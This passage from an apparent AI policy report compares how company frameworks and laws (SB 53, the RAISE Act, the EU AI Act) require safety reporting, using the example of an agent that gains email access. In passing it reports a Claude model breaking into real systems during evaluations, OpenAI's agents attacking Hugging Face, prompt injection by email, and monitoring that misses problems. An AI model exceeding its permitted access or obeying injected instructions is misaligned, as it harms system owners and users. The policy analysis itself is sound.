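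A fixed reporting schedule can also leave a new product uncovered for months if it comes out just after the cut-off. Anthropic's system cards partly fill this gap, and its off-cycle rule covers large jumps in capability. For example, the August report omitted Opus 5, but the model had a system card.

### Reporting continuously

Urgent findings are the best reason to report continuously. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. Publishing within a day gave other companies time to strengthen their defences, which they would not have had if OpenAI had waited for the launch report. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development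 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, so readers have to accept that results published this quickly may change.

Continuous monitoring can also use evidence from real customers. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. For an agent, this might include how often users reverse its actions. But most of the data will stay with the provider and the authorities, so the public won't necessarily get regularly updated results.

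Monitoring detects only the problems it is set up to detect. Mowshowitz points to 141,006 cases in which a Claude model had unintended internet access during an evaluation, including three in which it broke into real systems. Anthropic found them only through a large review of old records after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A page of results from Anthropic's regular monitoring would have looked normal until then.

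Frequent updates are also hard for outsiders to check. METR needed about twelve weeks to publish its more thorough review of the August report, so it could not review a new assessment every week in the same depth. A running page like OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub would also have to keep its old figures. Continuous results work best for a few simple measures with stable tests, while conclusions about serious risks need a dated report that someone can examine.

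### An agent that gains access to email

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages calendars, then updates it to read and send email while keeping the same model. Strangers can now reach the agent by emailing the user, so any prompt-injection rate measured before the update no longer describes the product.

If the company also trains the model, most of the rules in the table still wouldn't require a new public result:

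- Anthropic's policy has no trigger for a new tool. The next Risk Report might mention the change if it affected a catastrophic risk.
- OpenAI's framework covers significant new features, but only if they make the existing reports on severe risks inapplicable. Email access probably doesn't change what a model knows about biological weapons.
- Google's framework would require a new assessment if email counted as a meaningful new capability of the model. That seems unlikely when only the product has changed.
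- SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to substantial modification of a frontier model. A new connection to a mailbox leaves the model as it was, though a regulator could conceivably take a broader view.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a new report, because it lists access to additional tools among the changes that can require an update. The developer would have to update its Model Report before release only if it found that email access undermines its conclusion about systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. But it would send the update to the AI Office, and would publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

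Whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply depends on what the agent is for. An agent that only books meetings would normally fall outside them, but one that screens job applicants, as Zara does, would be covered from December 2027 if its provider sells it in the EU. Adding email access could then count as a substantial modification if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment and it affected compliance. The provider would have to reassess the system, usually by itself, and update its entry in the public database, but neither step would require it to publish an attack success rate.

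None of these seven rules clearly requires the result a customer would most want after the update. An attack on a real customer probably wouldn't change that. SB 53 limits critical safety incidents to events such as death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or \$1 billion in damage. A stolen mailbox would fall far short of these criteria. Data-protection law may require the company to notify the people affected, but not to publish how often such attacks succeed.

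Fewer of the rules apply if the company bought its model from someone else, as most of the builders in the AI Agent Index did. The company policies bind only the developers that wrote them, and the two state laws cover companies that train frontier models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for the modified version only if the changes use more than about a third of the original training compute, and connecting a model to a mailbox uses no training compute.

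The high-risk rules are the main exception, since they depend on how a system is used rather than the size of its model. They can even apply to a business customer. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk recruitment agent by connecting it to email can become its provider under the law and take over the duty to assess it. The employer may have no test environment and no access to the model developer's results, so it would need information from the agent's suppliers to do the assessment properly.
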